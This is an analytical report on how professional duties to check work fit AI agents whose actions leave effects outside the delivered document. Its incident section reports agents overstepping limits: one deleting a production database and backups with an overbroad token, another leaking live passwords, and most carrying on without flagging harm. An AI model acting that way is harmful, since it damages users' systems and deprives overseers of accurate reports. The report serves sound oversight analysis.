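# What Professional Duties to Check AI Work Assume About How Much of It Can Be Seen

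## Duties to check professional work, and what AI agents change

Lawyers, doctors, accountants and engineers do work that most of their clients cannot judge. The state licenses them to do it, often exclusively, and in exchange they are responsible for the quality of the work they deliver, including work they did not do themselves. A law partner relies on an associate's research and a surgeon on a radiologist's reading, and each has a verification duty, meaning some obligation to check the work before relying on it, signing it or passing it on.

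Duties to check professional work are much older than AI. Most of them developed around work that could be handed to the responsible person to read, such as a brief, a clinical note, a working paper or a drawing. That arrangement works reasonably well for software that writes text but is a poor fit for software that takes actions.

### Competence, review, supervision and the standard of care

When a junior engineer works out the size of a steel beam and a senior engineer approves the drawing, competence means that the senior engineer knows enough structural engineering to do the calculation, or at least to tell a good one from a bad one. Review means checking the numbers for this particular beam. Supervision means training the junior engineer, whose work the senior engineer answers for, giving instructions and following up over months. The standard of care is what a reasonable engineer would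 have done in the senior engineer's position, and a court applies it afterwards if the beam fails and someone sues for negligence.

People often meet one of these obligations without meeting another. An engineer who knows steel thoroughly may approve the drawing without opening the calculation. Another may read every line and still miss the error because their career has been in timber. A department head may train the junior well but never see the drawing, which is adequate supervision without review. If the beam holds, none of these failures leads to damages, because a negligence claim requires harm.

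Courts define the standard of care by comparing professionals with others in their field. *Professional Liability of an Architect/Engineer* (New Jersey Courts, 1995), a model jury instruction, sets the standard for architects as the knowledge, skill, judgment and taste that the average architect has and uses, in the same or similar communities, at the time of the work. The same instruction applies to engineers, with "taste" removed. Architects need not be perfect, and a bad result alone does not prove a lack of care. If two designs each have substantial support in the profession, an architect is not negligent for choosing the one that turns out badly. But an architect cannot use judgment as an excuse for doing what standard practice forbids or omitting what it requires. Jurors rarely know what standard practice is, so expert witnesses usually have to explain it.

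English law reaches a similar position through two medical cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, and under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must withstand logical analysis. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, addressed AI in 2026. It described reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The law firm thinks *Bolam* will probably stay central.

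A standard based on what colleagues do changes as their practice changes. If nearly every practitioner comes to skip a certain check, skipping it starts to look like ordinary practice. *Bolitho* is one limit on this. In the United States, the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the common law many judges follow, now defines reasonable medical care by the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent, but accepts that juries can sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards. Custom can also become stricter. According to Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026), professionals do not generally have to use AI yet, but as the tools become established, ignoring a suitable one may come to count as a lapse.

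Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An AI tool is not a person, so, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains for the UK, the doctrine does not cover the tool's own actions, though an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly. A client harmed by a junior's mistake can hold the firm liable by showing that the junior was careless, but when an AI tool makes the same mistake, the client has to find a person who chose, instructed or checked the tool badly.

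Sometimes no such human exists. Clyde & Co describes what happens when a clinician reasonably relies on an AI tool, the output is wrong and a patient comes to harm. The clinician will argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to claim against the tool's developer or supplier. A few institutions have less room to argue, because they owe duties that they cannot delegate. In an example from the law firm Burges Salmon, an NHS trust cannot escape liability to its patients by blaming a third-party developer for the defect. In other cases, liability depends heavily on whether somebody checked and on what a reasonable person would have checked.

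### Who enforces them

Licensing bodies such as state bars, medical boards and engineering boards can reprimand individual practitioners or take away their licences without waiting for harm to occur. Under the State Bar of California's *Purpose and Function of the Rules of Professional Conduct*, the official comment to the state's first conduct rule, a breach of the rules is a ground for discipline but not, by itself, for a lawsuit. The lawyers' rules published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch make the same distinction and warn about opponents who invoke the rules as procedural weapons. Under both texts, a breach may still serve as evidence against the lawyer in a civil case.

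Courts enforce the standard of care by awarding damages, but only to someone who proves a duty, a breach and resulting harm. A lawyer who files a brief without reading it therefore owes no damages if the brief turns out to be sound, but may well have broken a conduct rule. Judges can also use their authority over proceedings to sanction a lawyer for a bad filing without waiting for a client to complain.

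Other regulators oversee firms, products and markets rather than individuals. For example, an audit regulator inspects a firm's files, and a building department rejects plans that have no seal.

Insurers have no power over a professional's licence, but because they pay many of the claims, they can decide what to cover and what to ask before renewing a policy. Clyde & Co warns insurers about "silent AI", meaning policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. The firm also suggests that defendants may need to preserve evidence of training, system validation, audit trails and the degree of human oversight. A professional in a dispute may therefore have to prove that they checked the work.

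### What a signature does

A signature, seal or certificate links a named person to a claim about the work. Lawyers sign court papers, doctors sign notes and orders, auditors sign an opinion on a company's accounts, and engineers stamp drawings with a seal that typically carries their name and licence number. A certificate states the claim in words, for instance that a balance sheet matches the books. These marks mean that the signer has done what the relevant rule requires, such as reading the document or directing the people who produced it, and is accountable if they have not. Few of the marks mean that the signer produced the work personally.

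Accountants' liability can depend on exactly what they claim, as *Ultramares v. Touche*, decided by New York's highest court in 1931, shows. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender relied on the certificate. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make the accountants liable to the lender for negligence alone. But in the certificate, the firm had not only given an opinion on the company's financial condition but also stated as fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books. Accountants who state a fact as true to their own knowledge, when they have no such knowledge, can be liable for fraud even if they believed it, and the court sent the fraud claim back for a new trial.

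The law ties responsibility to a signature for practical reasons. The person who receives a signed document usually cannot repeat the work and needs to know that someone competent is responsible for it. A signature also makes it easier to find the person at fault. The US Supreme Court gave another reason in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a case about the federal rule that requires lawyers to sign court papers. The Court held that the penalty for a baseless filing fell on the lawyer who signed and not on the law firm, because the rule was meant to impress on that lawyer a responsibility that nobody else could take over. Since an amendment in 1993, firms normally share the penalty, but the idea remains that the person signing must stop and ask whether the work was checked.

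Many professionals accept the same responsibility for work they do with AI. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 47% of respondents put final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work on the individual professional. The company, which sells AI tools to these professions, calls this answer unambiguous, although more than half of the respondents did not give it.

A signature also has an edge. It sits on a document, and what it vouches for, in the first place, is that document.

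### From a chatbot to an agent

In its simplest form, a chatbot takes a question and returns one text. A false statement in that text has no effect until somebody believes it, copies it or sends it on, so a reviewer can step in before then. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly.

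An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through other software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the system plans how to make progress on the task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. ("Plans" here means producing output that would count as planning if it came from a person.) A language model supplies the plans. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. The harness can include approval checkpoints that limit what the agent does without a human. Further software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services.

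Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot for a letter to a supplier about a missing invoice. The accountant reads the letter before deciding whether to send it. Now suppose the accountant asks an agent to sort out the supplier's account. The agent might open the ledger, search a mailbox for the invoice, write to the supplier, correct an entry and hand over a one-page memo. The memo is the deliverable, the finished product that the accountant asked for and normally reads. The message to the supplier and the corrected entry are outside the memo, and both took effect before the accountant read it.

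Agents also pass work to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes delegation among the components of one system from delegation between separate agents, and notes that some designs include fixed checkpoints for human oversight. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI systems delegate, includes a planner, an enterprise data analyst and a financial market analyst that can only read, as well as an "office report builder" and an "external workflow operator" that can also make changes. If one of the analysts misreads a table, the mistake can reach the finished report as an ordinary-looking figure, and someone who reads only the report won't see the step where it was made.

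Users cannot always tell which of the two kinds of system they are using. Staufer and colleagues compiled an index of products that work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, act directly on their environment and adapt to new tasks. In practice, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls without help and have write access to a computer. Of the 30 products that qualified, 12 were chat applications, so the same chat window can return a paragraph or take action. Professional competence includes learning which of these a product will do, and within what limits. Makers do not always help with this, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in the index.

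The example of the beam and the two engineers is hard to reconcile with any of this. Cripps treats AI as a tool like any other, which seems right for liability, since an AI system cannot be liable for anything. In daily use, though, an agent resembles the junior engineer more than the calculator, because it takes steps that nobody dictated. A senior engineer who had left a junior alone with the client file for an afternoon would want to see the drawing, and would probably also ask whether the junior had sent any letters. Technical tests help only to a limited extent. They are most useful in software, where a program can test code and errors surface quickly, but in law, as Reid and colleagues observe, verification takes a qualified practitioner.

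Professional firms are already bringing agents in. Typical legal uses, according to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), include revising pleadings over several rounds, preparing discovery responses (the exchange of evidence before trial) and handling client intake. For the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), researchers surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government. Only 15% said that their organisation used agentic tools, and another 53% that it was planning or considering them. Those answers date from around the start of 2026, so the share using agents is probably higher by now, and the survey did not cover medicine or engineering as professions. In April EY (2026), one of the world's largest accounting firms, announced that it was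 building a multi-agent system into the platform that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audits. (The figures give the platform's reach, which may be well above the number of auditors who actually use the agents.)

One American attorney in the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey was uneasy about a machine acting on a lawyer's behalf without concrete review. "I like the idea of prompting and reviewing a result", the attorney said. The remark raises a similar question for all four professions. Does a duty to check work assume that the professional can see all of it? If an AI agent leaves part of its work where the professional does not look, what would the duty have to require instead, and could anyone carry it out?

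## What an AI agent produces besides the document it delivers

The agent that sorted out the supplier's account left its work in the memo, the supplier's inbox and the ledger. Each is an "output surface", this report's own working term for any place where an AI system's work leaves content or an effect.

An output surface is hidden if the responsible professional does not see it in the ordinary course of review, even if nobody has concealed it. The accountant could open the sent-mail folder and read the message to the supplier, but if the office's routine is to read the memo and sign off, the folder is hidden.

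Current products can leave work in many places. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, can run code with internet access, operate a browser, keep files between sessions and pass parts of a task to sub-agents, according to Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a university help page. OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, are always on. Each has its own computer and works across whatever apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

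### Lasting effects and traces

An agent's lasting effects are the changes that remain after it stops, such as sent emails, edited files, new database entries and calendar items. The rest of what it produces consists of traces of the process: tool calls (the model's requests to run a search, open a file or send a message), intermediate drafts, reasoning text and messages between agents.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from malicious instructions planted in material they read, formalizes a similar distinction between an internal context *c*, which holds the dialogue, intermediate reasoning and tool outputs, and an external environment *o*, such as an inbox, a calendar or a file system. The model produces an action *a* from the context, and the harness then updates the context to T_int(*a*, *c*) and the environment to T_ext(*a*, *o*). For instance, sending an email adds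 an entry to the agent's context and a message to somebody's inbox, and the message remains there even if the entry is deleted.

*AgentSentry*, a paper about what influences the model, treats saved memory as internal. For a professional, though, saved memory is more like a lasting effect. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, and deleting a chat does not automatically delete memories that came from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A mistaken note about a client could therefore affect a draft in an unrelated matter months later. OpenAI also tells healthcare customers not to enter patient information when using its newer memory feature, because their health-privacy agreements do not cover that feature.

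Queries are also easy to misclassify, because a search looks like reading even though the agent has to send something to get an answer. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may share relevant parts of the conversation, and sometimes existing memories, with that app. The app's provider then handles them under its own terms. If a query contains a client's name and the facts of a dispute, it has a lasting effect, because a third party now has that information even if the agent discards the results.

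Traces and lasting effects aren't perfectly distinct, because a trace becomes a lasting effect once it is stored. *Dear diary*, an article by the security company Kaspersky, describes an OpenAI feature called Computer History that saves copies of the important parts of a user's conversations in plain text files on the user's computer. The other people in those conversations don't know that the copies exist, and the copies can leak like any other document.

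### A constructed case: one brief and eight other effects

In an invented case, a litigation lawyer asks an agent to prepare a response to a motion, a request the other side has made to the court. The agent makes 214 tool calls and leaves nine lasting effects.

| Lasting effect | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Brief (the deliverable) | 1 | None |
| Emails | 3 | One attaches a privileged memo |
| Edits to shared files | 2 | None |
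| Calendar deadline | 1 | Wrong date |
| Saved memory note | 1 | None |
| Query to an outside service | 1 | None |

The lawyer now verifies the brief perfectly, reading every line, opening every case it cites and comparing every quotation with the original. The brief contains no errors, so she finds none and signs it.

Meanwhile the calendar gives a filing date a week after the real one, and a scheduling email to the opposing lawyers has gone out with a confidential memo to the client attached. The lawyer could not have found either problem by checking the brief, however careful she was, because neither is in it. This is different from the familiar worry that reviewers get tired or trust the machine too much.

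The two errors also differ in how long they can still be corrected. The email was sent before the lawyer opened the brief, so even discovering the error promptly could not prevent the disclosure. The wrong deadline does no harm until the true date passes, and anyone who looks at the calendar before then can correct it.

A decent law firm would probably catch both. Many firms have staff who calculate court deadlines independently, and agents can ask for permission before they send anything. OpenAI says ChatGPT Work lets users approve important actions as it works. The constructed case assumes that the firm has neither safeguard, or has switched them off.

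Requiring approval helps only to the extent that the request shows what the action will do. A lawyer who sees the text of an email and the file name of its attachment may well click "yes" without opening the file. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a close parallel in software in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of how coding agents misuse files. An agent asks permission to run an ordinary-looking build command, but the request doesn't show that a malicious component will read the user's login key and change their settings. They add that when requests come too often, many users approve them all blindly or turn them off.

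### Documented harm outside the deliverable

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, and all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of a system where developers can try things safely. Techzine reports that the agent had a credentials problem and tried to fix it with an access token. The token was meant for a limited function but gave broad control over the company's cloud infrastructure.

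Someone reviewing the agent's work in staging would have been looking at the wrong system. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, the company's founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data but could do nothing about it. The deletion was not strictly hidden, but it was over before a person could act. Much of the detail comes from Crane's account, but the basic facts of the deletion do not seem to be in dispute.

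In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported a quieter case in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*. During a routine code review, an AI assistant could not find a configuration file, so it collected all of the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and leaked live passwords. The review would normally deliver a set of comments on the code, and those comments could have been excellent despite the leak.

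Single incidents are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, and examined the impact of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of these, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords. A project folder usually holds much more than the deliverable, so harm probably reached beyond the deliverable in more than 42% of these cases.

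In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the reports that recorded what users knew, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later and 8% remained unaware. The 83% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because people mostly report harm they have noticed. None of these percentages is a rate per task, because people don't file reports when an agent behaves well. The whole sample also comes from agents working on users' own computers, mainly in software development, so it is still unknown how often agents in law firms or hospitals leave errors outside the deliverable.

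### Why a surface is hidden

A professional may fail to see an output surface for several quite different reasons, and the documentation of current products has examples of each.

An AI agent may change a file and leave no record of what the file contained before. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves snapshots of files so that users can go back to an earlier version. According to Anthropic's documentation, the snapshots cover edits the agent makes with its own editing tools, but not changes it makes through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. They also usually miss edits by sub-agents. A transcript may still contain the command, but a command to run a program does not list every file that the program changes.

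In other cases a record exists but the reviewer does not see its contents. Firms can send events from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with users' files and apps, to their own monitoring systems, but only after an administrator sets up the export. By default, current versions leave out the text of prompts, the responses and the inputs to tools, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The events still include metadata, such as which tool ran, when, and whether it succeeded. In the constructed case, the firm might see that the agent used an email tool three times without failure, but not that one message had a privileged memo attached. Similarly, ChatGPT's memory summary gives only a high-level view and can omit things that the system remembers.

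The reason may also be the length of the log. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can run to hundreds of rounds of tool use. Reading the 214 calls in the constructed case, which produced one motion, would take 107 minutes at thirty seconds each. If each lasting effect took a single call, 205 of the calls changed nothing outside the agent, and the two harmful ones make up less than 1% of the log. A lawyer with full access to that log could honestly say she had been shown everything and still have missed the harmful calls.

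Other parties hold some of the records. ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, kept screenshots and browsing history in the user's conversation. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, the compliance logs available to the user's employer included the conversation but not individual actions, such as requests to apps. A junior using the product could therefore see more than the supervising partner. When an agent calls an outside service, that service has its own record of the query, which the firm may have no right to inspect.

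What the firm can see also changes quickly. In a help page archived in late March 2026, Anthropic warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in its audit logs, compliance interface or data exports, and that conversation history stayed on users' computers. It advised customers who needed audit trails not to enable the product for regulated work. The company has since extended its compliance interface to Cowork and Claude Code, in a test version that lets Enterprise customers retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity together. But Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists exceptions, including Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Two lawyers doing the same task with the same model could leave very different records, depending on their subscription and how they accessed the model.

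Finally, the record may have been deleted. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and deleted data cannot be recovered, so a customer who wants the logs for longer has to keep downloading them. Claude Code by default deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after it last saved one. Those periods are reasonable for fixing a recent mistake, but very short for a profession in which a client may complain, or an inspector may open the file, years after the work.

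All of this concerns whether anyone can get at a record. Whether the record is accurate is a separate problem.

### Hard cases for the definition

The file that contains the brief may also contain tracked changes, comments or the name of another client whose document served as a template. The lawyer has not reviewed this metadata by reading the page, even though it is part of the deliverable. Because the agent's work left it there, the metadata is a separate output surface. It is hidden if she worked from a printout, so even the deliverable is not always fully visible.

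Omissions are harder to detect. *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article by the legal software company Filevine in the National Law Review, gives the example of an agent that misapplies a privilege filter and so leaves a key document out of the set that a firm must hand to the other side. The set is an output surface, and a lawyer can read every document in it without noticing the error. An omission is therefore a defect in a surface, not a surface itself. To find the gap, the lawyer needs something to compare the set with, such as a list of all the documents the firm collected. A trace might also help if it records the step at which the agent marked the document as privileged.

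A decision not to search may leave even less behind. Suppose the agent in the constructed case never checked whether the judge has special rules for responses to motions. If its reasoning text says the check is unnecessary, somebody could find that remark. But if the agent produced nothing on the subject, a lawyer who read all 214 calls would notice the missing search only if she already knew it ought to be there.

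The definition of an output surface probably shouldn't be stretched to include what an agent should have done but didn't. The point of listing output surfaces is to know where to look, and a definition that included omissions would be useless for this because there is no end to the places where something didn't happen. Someone who inspected every output surface would still have to check separately whether the work was complete.

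Another difficulty is that an agent can undo an action without undoing all of its effects. If the agent enters a wrong deadline and deletes it a minute later, before anyone sees it, only traces remain. But if the calendar has already alerted three colleagues, deleting the deadline does not withdraw the alerts. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user restores the local files to their earlier state, the report disappears but the changes to the database stay. Such an undo can leave the reviewer worse off, because it removes evidence of changes that are still in place.

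Their own system partly avoids this problem by storing an action that reverses each remote change it supports. The system can restore a database row to its old value this way, but it cannot take back information that another person has already received. Zhong and colleagues write that a leaked credential "cannot be unread", and the same is true of a privileged memo. In the constructed case, an apology asking the opposing lawyers to delete the email would not remove any of the nine lasting effects, and would itself be a tenth.

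## Law: verifying what is filed, cited or sent

In the constructed case, the lawyer checked the brief perfectly, and the mistakes were in an email and a calendar. Whether she broke a professional rule depends on what lawyers have to check, which recent American rules and guidance on AI usually call the tool's "output". That word could mean the text on her screen or everything the agent did.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

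The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body, writes model conduct rules that nearly every state has adopted in some form. In July 2024 its ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion is not binding, but state bars and courts often consult the committee's opinions when they interpret their own rules.

The committee wrote that a lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence. How much is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has already read some and found the tool's summaries of them accurate. Less checking may also be needed if the tool is designed for legal work or the task is modest, such as generating ideas, particularly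 if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives her good reason to rely on it.

This allowance for familiar tools is the part of the opinion most open to criticism. Legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were not especially reliable when the committee wrote. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found in tests that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those versions are long out of date and their successors are probably much better, but another objection does not depend on the error rate. A lawyer's experience with a tool includes only the errors she noticed. If she checks less because she has found few errors, she will find fewer still, and her confidence will grow whether or not it is justified. The vendor can also replace the underlying model without changing the product's name.

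On the other hand, partners treat people in much the same way. They read a new associate's work more closely than that of someone they have trusted for ten years, and few would want a rule that forbade this. The analogy is weaker for agents, because the lawyer's experience may be with a different kind of work. A lawyer who has read fifty of an agent's briefs may still know nothing about its emails.

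The committee was stricter about court papers. Before submitting AI-assisted material, lawyers have to review it, including the analysis and citations, and correct any errors. The committee counted a failure to include controlling authority among those errors. Finding a missing case takes some independent knowledge of the law or independent research.

The committee described generative AI as software that creates content, such as text, images or code, in response to a user's prompts. In its examples, the software gives the lawyer a summary, draft or argument, and the lawyer decides what to do with it. That was a fair description of most legal AI in the summer of 2024.

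### California's two drafts

The California State Bar's 2023 guidance on AI was not binding, according to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving principles from that guidance into the state's conduct rules, and to consider what else lawyers might need to know about AI agents. The State Bar's ethics committee, COPRAC, decided against a separate AI rule and proposed changes to the official comments on six existing rules.

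The first draft of California's proposed amendments, from March 2026, added a comment to Rule 1.1, the rule on competence. According to the text published by the State Bar of California, a lawyer using technology, including AI, would have to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. COPRAC rewrote this after the first round of public comments. The June version, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require a lawyer to exercise professional judgment over all aspects of the use of technology, including the inputs and outputs. It drops the general duty to verify output and keeps an express duty to verify only for cited authorities, meaning the cases, statutes and other sources of law that a lawyer relies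 on.

The June draft therefore covers more than the March draft but requires less. In the constructed case, the March wording probably required the lawyer to verify the email that the agent sends to opposing lawyers, because the technology generated the text and sending it is a use in the representation. The same goes for the calendar entry. But the March wording fits best when output, review and use happen in that order. When an agent sends an email, the output and the use are the same event, so the lawyer can comply only by stopping the email before it goes out.

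Under the June wording, the email and the calendar entry are plainly aspects of the lawyer's use of technology, as are the agent's permissions, the folders it can open and the decision to let it send anything. But the lawyer's duty is to exercise judgment, and she can do that by deciding not to review something. If she had thought about it and reasonably concluded that routine scheduling emails needed no review, she might well have satisfied the June text while breaching the March one.

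A good argument for the change is that the March comment applied to "any output" of "technology", not only of AI. Read literally, it would have required lawyers to independently verify a spreadsheet's sums and a spellchecker's corrections. Nobody would have enforced it that way, but lawyers would have broken the rule daily, so it would have been little use as a standard.

The surviving duty to verify depends on who receives the citation. A lawyer must verify that authorities cited to a client or another party exist and are accurate. For authorities cited to a court, a proposed comment on Rule 3.3, the rule on candour, adds that the lawyer must make sure none is fabricated, misstated or out of context. No equivalent provision covers a chronology of events or a table of damages, though an error in either could harm a client more than a bad citation. The lawyer must still exercise professional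 judgment over both.

COPRAC made a similar change to the duty to tell clients about AI. In March, a lawyer had to inform the client whenever the technology posed a significant risk or materially affected the representation, but in June the lawyer had to evaluate whether there was anything to communicate.

A comment on confidentiality, separate from the duty to verify citations, covers what the lawyer or the agent puts into a system. To "reveal" a client's information would include exposing it to an AI tool if this creates a substantial risk of use inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. The March version set a lower threshold, a "material risk" that someone might access, retain or use the information improperly. Under either version, an agent's query to an outside service could count as revealing information, depending on who runs the service and what it keeps.

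Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer commenting in a personal capacity, supported the June draft but objected to the phrase "all aspects". Morris (2026) argued in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* that the phrase, taken literally, could oblige lawyers to reconstruct hidden technical operations they have no meaningful way to inspect. He also argued that reading it as a duty to review only the end product could be inadequate for a high-risk autonomous task. Morris would instead limit the duty to material aspects, expressly including material recommendations, decisions and actions, with more review where the technology has more autonomy or an error would be more serious.

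Adding "actions" would be an improvement because it would make clear that an email or a deletion counts. "Material" is harder to apply because a lawyer often learns that a scheduling email was material only after finding that it had the wrong attachment.

The second comment period closed on 6 August 2026, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page now lists the AI amendments for a third round, open until 12 January 2027. Neither draft is in force, and the wording could change again. Even if the California Supreme Court approves a comment like either draft, a lawyer would not face discipline under Rule 1.1 for one ordinary lapse, because the rule forbids only incompetence that is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated.

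### Signing a court paper

*Pavelic* concerned the signature rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims and denials have a proper basis. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

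The test of a reasonable inquiry is objective, so good faith is not enough. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a publisher of trade directories accused a competitor of copying ten listings in which it said it had planted errors. The judge's clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no error. The US Supreme Court upheld a penalty against the publisher, which had signed some of the papers itself, although nobody had shown that it acted in bad faith.

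What counts as a "reasonable inquiry" under Rule 11 depends on the circumstances. When that standard entered the rule in 1983, the drafting committee listed factors such as how much time the signer had, whether they had to rely on the client for the facts, and whether they depended on another lawyer. The standard has therefore always allowed some reliance on other people's work.

The rule applies to pleadings, motions and other papers that a lawyer presents to the court. A party who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. This procedure works for a brief with a false citation, because the court can disregard the brief, but not for an email that the other side has already read.

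California's equivalent, section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, is almost the same, and the state legislature has just added to it through Senate Bill 574. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 75–0, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), has no urgency clause and sets no effective date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule.

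The law requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of AI outputs and to correct errors in any material they use. It is stricter about citations in court papers. A paper may not contain any citation that a lawyer responsible for submitting it "has not personally verified", whether or not AI supplied the citation. Lawyers must also disclose to the court their use of generative AI in documents they submit, and may not delegate the practice of law to it. They may not enter confidential information into an AI system unless access is restricted to the lawyer and to authorised people who are bound to protect the information.

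Legislators weakened the citation standard in the Assembly. The version that passed the Senate required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to the Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly*. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that the Assembly amendments removed the words "read and". A lawyer who runs every citation through a commercial checking service and studies the results could now claim to have personally verified them without opening a single case. This check would probably establish that the cases exist, but it would be much weaker evidence that they support the argument. Courts will have to decide whether it is enough.

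SB 574 doesn't define "outputs", but it defines generative AI as a system that can generate synthetic content such as text, images, video and audio, so an output is most naturally read as a piece of content. An agent's email or calendar entry would qualify because it is text, but a deleted file or a changed access setting probably would not.

The lawyer in the constructed case would have to take reasonable steps to verify the calendar date, because a date can be inaccurate. That requirement is harder to apply to the email, which went to the wrong people but may be accurate in every word, with an exact copy of the privileged memo attached. The new confidentiality provision doesn't help either, because it covers what people put into AI systems, not what those systems send out. The lawyer's older duty to keep client confidences still applies to the email, but SB 574 adds very little to that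 duty.

Other states have also acted this year. New York's court rules now include Part 161, which also uses a certification, so the duty applies to papers that a lawyer presents to a court. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, are advisory and cover more of a lawyer's work. They treat verification as part of diligence and include a separate guideline for AI that records, transcribes or summarises conversations.

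On 8 January 2026 Colorado's Supreme Court approved several amendments to its rules of professional conduct to address the use and potential misuse of generative AI, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). They took effect immediately, but a summer agenda from the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) shows its rules committee preparing to hear a bar task force's recommendations on AI, along with reports on other states' AI amendments and on proposed changes to the ABA's model rules.

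### Fabricated citations

Most of this rulemaking responds to lawyers filing briefs that cite cases invented by AI. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking it. Several of the cases it cited did not exist. A federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

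English judges took a similar view in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covered two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim about a homeless man's housing. In the other, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources before relying on it, whether they did the research themselves or took it from someone else. It compared this duty to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the most serious cases could lead to contempt of court proceedings.

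The California case behind SB 574 is *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Shu Firm's *California's SB 574* recounts that the state's Court of Appeal sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained fabricated quotations and other AI-generated errors, and emphasised that lawyers must personally read and verify what they cite. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated, and the court fined the lawyer $10,000. It declined to award anything to the opposing side, partly because that side's lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

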